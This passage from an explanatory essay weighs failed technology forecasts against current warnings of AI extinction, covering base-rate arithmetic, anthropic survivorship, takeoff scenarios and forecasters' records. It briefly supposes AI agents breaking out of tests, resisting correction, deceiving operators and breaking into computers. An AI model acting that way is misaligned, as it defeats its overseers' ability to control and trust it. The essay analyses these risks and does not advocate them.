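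Lists of failed forecasts can exaggerate in the same way as the headlines did. In 1988 Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. When he reread the paper he seems to have had in mind, by Bernard Widrow, he found only a prediction that people would teach the new machine "with the language of men". He admitted that he had exaggerated the claim while criticising it as overstated.

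### How much a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much past false alarms should matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of new technologies, or 50 in every 1,000, are about to do enormous harm, and that people warn about 90 per cent of these. The value of a warning then depends on how often people also warn about the 950 safe ones.

| | People warn about 80% of safe technologies | People warn about 20% of safe technologies |
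|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies with a warning | 45 | 45 |
| Safe technologies with a warning | 760 | 190 |
| Chance that a technology with a warning is dangerous | 45 in 805, or about 5.6% | 45 in 235, or about 19% |

A warning raises the probability only from 5 per cent to 5.6 per cent in the first case, but nearly quadruples it in the second. The argument from precedent is, in effect, that the world is like the first case. If that is right, people should mostly ignore the warning, but they should not feel safer for having heard it. A warning would be a sign of safety only if people warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones.

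Which case is closer to the truth depends on whose warnings count. Pundits and newspapers have raised many false alarms, but the people who build a technology have much less often said that it might kill everyone. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, not that it would end the human race. When an amateur sued in 2008, fearing that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the earth, the physicists reassured the public. Many leading AI researchers, by contrast, are themselves warning that AI might kill everyone. This is a good reason to put recent warnings closer to the second case, although Wiener was also an expert and his forecast of a depression was wrong. There are too few comparable examples to work out a real percentage.

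False alarms matter only to someone relying on the forecaster's word. Evidence from the machines themselves is separate. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test, and that this is three times as likely (again an invented figure) if the danger is near as if it is not. Even in the first case, the probability then rises from 5.6 per cent to about 15 per cent. Wiener's mistake about factories does not affect that calculation, which rests on what the agents did.

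The history is still a reason not to read too much into such evidence. In 1982 *Fortune*, quoted by Muehlhauser, described a "first-step fallacy" in AI research, the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. Early researchers made this mistake about chess. Someone who concludes from one break-in that humans will lose control could be making the same mistake, and researchers can find out by testing more capable systems under safe conditions.

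### Why no extinction forecast has ever come true

People can only look back on extinction forecasts that failed, because nobody would have survived one that came true. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on whether physics experiments could destroy the earth, makes the general point that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Whether the danger was large or small, people would therefore find that every past extinction forecast had been wrong.

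This point applies to fewer failed forecasts than it may seem to. Many people would have survived the famines on Lewis's list, so those forecasts failed in the ordinary way. People would also survive servitude, and perhaps replacement, and could report that either had happened.

Researchers disagree about whether our survival makes the past look safer than it was. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions from how often they have happened. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) denies that there is such a bias.

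Suppose half of all inhabited planets are safe, and each of the others has an even chance of losing all its inhabitants in any century. After ten centuries, only about one in 1,000 of the dangerous planets still has survivors, so anyone still alive is almost certainly on a safe planet. The question is difficult because no survivor on either kind of planet has an extinction in their past, so its absence seems to be no evidence of which kind they are on.

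Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about what would happen if people lived alongside machines more capable than themselves, because they never have. It is better evidence about asteroids, which have been hitting the earth throughout its history.

Other signs of trouble would probably come before extinction. AI systems might resist correction, deceive their operators or break into computers without permission, and people would survive to record it. Forecasts of these earlier stages can therefore build up a track record, as they began to do with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

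Whether such signs will appear early enough to be useful is another matter. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the disagreement for the RAND Corporation. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They describe three positions:

- **Gradual takeoff.** AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Companies release each improvement before the next, which gives everyone years to notice and respond.
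- **Rapid takeoff.** Once AI can do most AI research, years of progress take months or weeks. This could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders see any effect.
- **Persistent bottlenecks.** Shortages of hardware, data or new ideas slow progress even after AI can do all the research, and superintelligence may take another decade or more.

The most useful evidence would be how much AI research machines already do. But the laboratories have the best data, and Sarma and colleagues say the laboratories have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. If the rapid view is right, only a company's own staff might see the last useful warning.

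### Who has forecast AI well

Newspapers gave a misleading picture of what early AI researchers expected. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares public predictions of human-level AI from different periods. The median prediction in the whole collection was that it was 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been less than 2 per cent.

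Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in 1972 thought computers would take more than 20 years to reach adult human intelligence. AI Impacts counts 63 respondents and Muehlhauser 67. Of these, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, but it is approximate because the survey offered no choices between 20 and 50. The largest group expected computers to reach that level only after about 2022, so their forecast has not failed. It would also have made a weaker magazine story than the predictions of Simon and Minsky.

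Studying only the failures creates another distortion. Suppose that in 2000 three people predicted human-level AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2026 the first two forecasts have failed, but the third still has four years left. Anyone who collects only the failed forecasts will conclude that people in 2000 expected human-level AI sooner than they did. AI Impacts finds this error in a well-known study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who used failed forecasts to judge current ones. Muehlhauser adds that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the collection come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He therefore draws no strong conclusions from them.

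More recently, forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they greatly underestimated progress, and that AI experts later underestimated it even more.

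The experts had done well a few years earlier. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found six dates too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different experts, and nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted and none later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

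Alexander suspects that the first group was partly lucky. People may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date, and in 2016 that number happened to be right. The experts also said that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2061, but every occupation only in 2138, although the two questions are nearly the same.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, thinks the people who worried about AI early have earned more trust. In 2015 he criticised effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, for focusing on a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says he was wrong. He praises Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford for very accurate forecasts of AI in 2025, although they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly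 of OpenAI, forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expects it to reach $650 to $700 billion. Matthews is not a neutral judge, since he works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her best-known forecast. He also admits that some futurists with similar ideas have forecast badly.

Prominent sceptics have bad records too. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Dan Luu examined Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", yet its revenue rose by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. But Luu had earlier found well-known futurists just as unreliable. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil credit him with getting 86 per cent of one set of predictions right, whereas Luu counted 7 per cent.

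These records mostly cover how fast AI improves and how much money it makes. Someone can forecast both correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone, and a sceptic who misjudged Meta's revenue may still be right about extinction. The experts who best foresaw the technology deserve a hearing on what it will do next, but nobody yet has a long record of forecasting the harm.

Failed warnings can also do harm even if they are not evidence against later ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, thinks people who say human-level AI is about to arrive have oversold it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" in which nobody listens when such a machine does arrive. In September 2026, though, most Americans polled by Quinnipiac were still concerned about AI's threat to human survival.
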